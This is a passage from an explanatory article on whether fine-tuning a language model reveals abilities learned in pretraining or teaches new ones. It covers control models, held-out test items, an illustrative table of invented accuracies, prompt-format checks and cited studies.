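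*No Second Run* also compares checkpoints of the new model before and after a small, fixed amount of SFT. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion pretraining tokens, the average base score hardly changed, while the average score after SFT rose from 70.5 to 72.9. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.80 for 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.44 for ten later ones. The two averages use different benchmarks, which may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, a team that watched only the base scores might have stopped pretraining too soon.

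### A test that separates revealing from teaching

A team can estimate how much fine-tuning reveals by giving the same examples to two models, one with the relevant pretraining and one without. Suppose the skill is converting dates between two calendars. The control model has the same design and training as the base model, except that its developers removed all text about one of the calendars. These are invented accuracies on dates that neither model saw in fine-tuning:

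| Fine-tuning examples | Base model | Control model |
|---|---|---|
| None, best prompt | 6% | 2% |
| 100 | 55% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 74% | 72% |

With 100 examples, the base model gains 49 points and the control gains 2, so the examples alone can't explain the base model's improvement. With 10,000 examples, both models have learned the skill, so a team that tried only that many would see little sign of what pretraining contributed. If both models had improved at the same rate throughout, the examples would probably have taught the skill to both.

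Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used speed of learning in a similar way in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. When they fine-tuned small models, some abilities seemed to disappear but returned after only a few more training steps. They concluded that fine-tuning had mostly left the abilities intact and covered them with a thin "wrapper".

Each fine-tuning set size needs its own runs, with several random seeds and a learning rate tuned for each model. The number of training steps should stay about the same across sizes. Otherwise, a larger set also means more training, and the team can't tell whether the extra data or the extra training helped.

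Testing on held-out items rules out answers memorised from the fine-tuning data. The biography models answered questions about the people in that data almost perfectly, but this didn't show whether they could retrieve facts from pretraining. For arbitrary facts, held-out items are nearly enough on their own, because learning some people's birthdays doesn't reveal anyone else's. If the model does better than guessing, the facts must have come from pretraining. Testing a skill also requires the control model, because a model can learn a rule from the fine-tuning examples and apply it to new cases.

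The held-out items should also break any accidental pattern in the fine-tuning examples. Jain and colleagues built a transformer that counted one letter in a string, then fine-tuned it to count another. In some of the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same amount. The model could get all of those examples right by counting the old letter and adding that amount, but it would fail on strings without the pattern.

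Pretraining a second model is expensive, so most teams would need a cheaper control. One option is to continue pretraining two copies of the base model on the same text, with invented facts or a made-up skill added to the text for only one copy. This tests whether the fine-tuning method can elicit what a model learned in pretraining, but it doesn't test the abilities the base model already had. An early checkpoint or a model with random weights is a weaker control because it also knows less about language in general. A useful check is to fine-tune both models on an unrelated task that neither has seen. If the control learns that task more slowly too, it may be worse at learning in general.

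For facts, researchers can compare different items instead of different models. *Memorization* (2025) describes an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B that could reproduce almost nothing from nine books. Fine-tuning on 500 or more examples noticeably improved its recall of five, and its recall of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* came close to the base model's roughly 90%. Recall of the other four didn't improve. Two of these were added to the online library after the model's training data ended, and the other two were obscure and may not have been in the data. The fine-tuning seems to have restored access to books the model had already memorised.

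Testing several prompt formats before fine-tuning shows whether the base model only misunderstood the request. If a better prompt raises the base model's score on calendar questions from 6% to 50%, fine-tuning that brings it to 55% has taught the model very little about calendars. The best format can change during pretraining, so *No Second Run* takes each checkpoint's highest score over several formats. But the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so it is safer to choose the format on one set of questions and measure the score on another.

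Fine-tuning may also succeed or fail because of where the examples came from. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 worked solutions from each of several collections, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Repeating the test with a second source and with more varied wording would show whether a poor result came from the model or from the examples.

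The same experiment can test the candidate-set hypothesis. Before fine-tuning, the team records the probability of the right answer to each held-out item under every prompt. If the hypothesis is correct, the gains from small fine-tuning sets should come mainly from items whose right answers already had a reasonable probability. If the base model also improves on items whose right answers had a probability near zero, and the control model doesn't, fine-tuning has probably brought out knowledge that the output scores missed.
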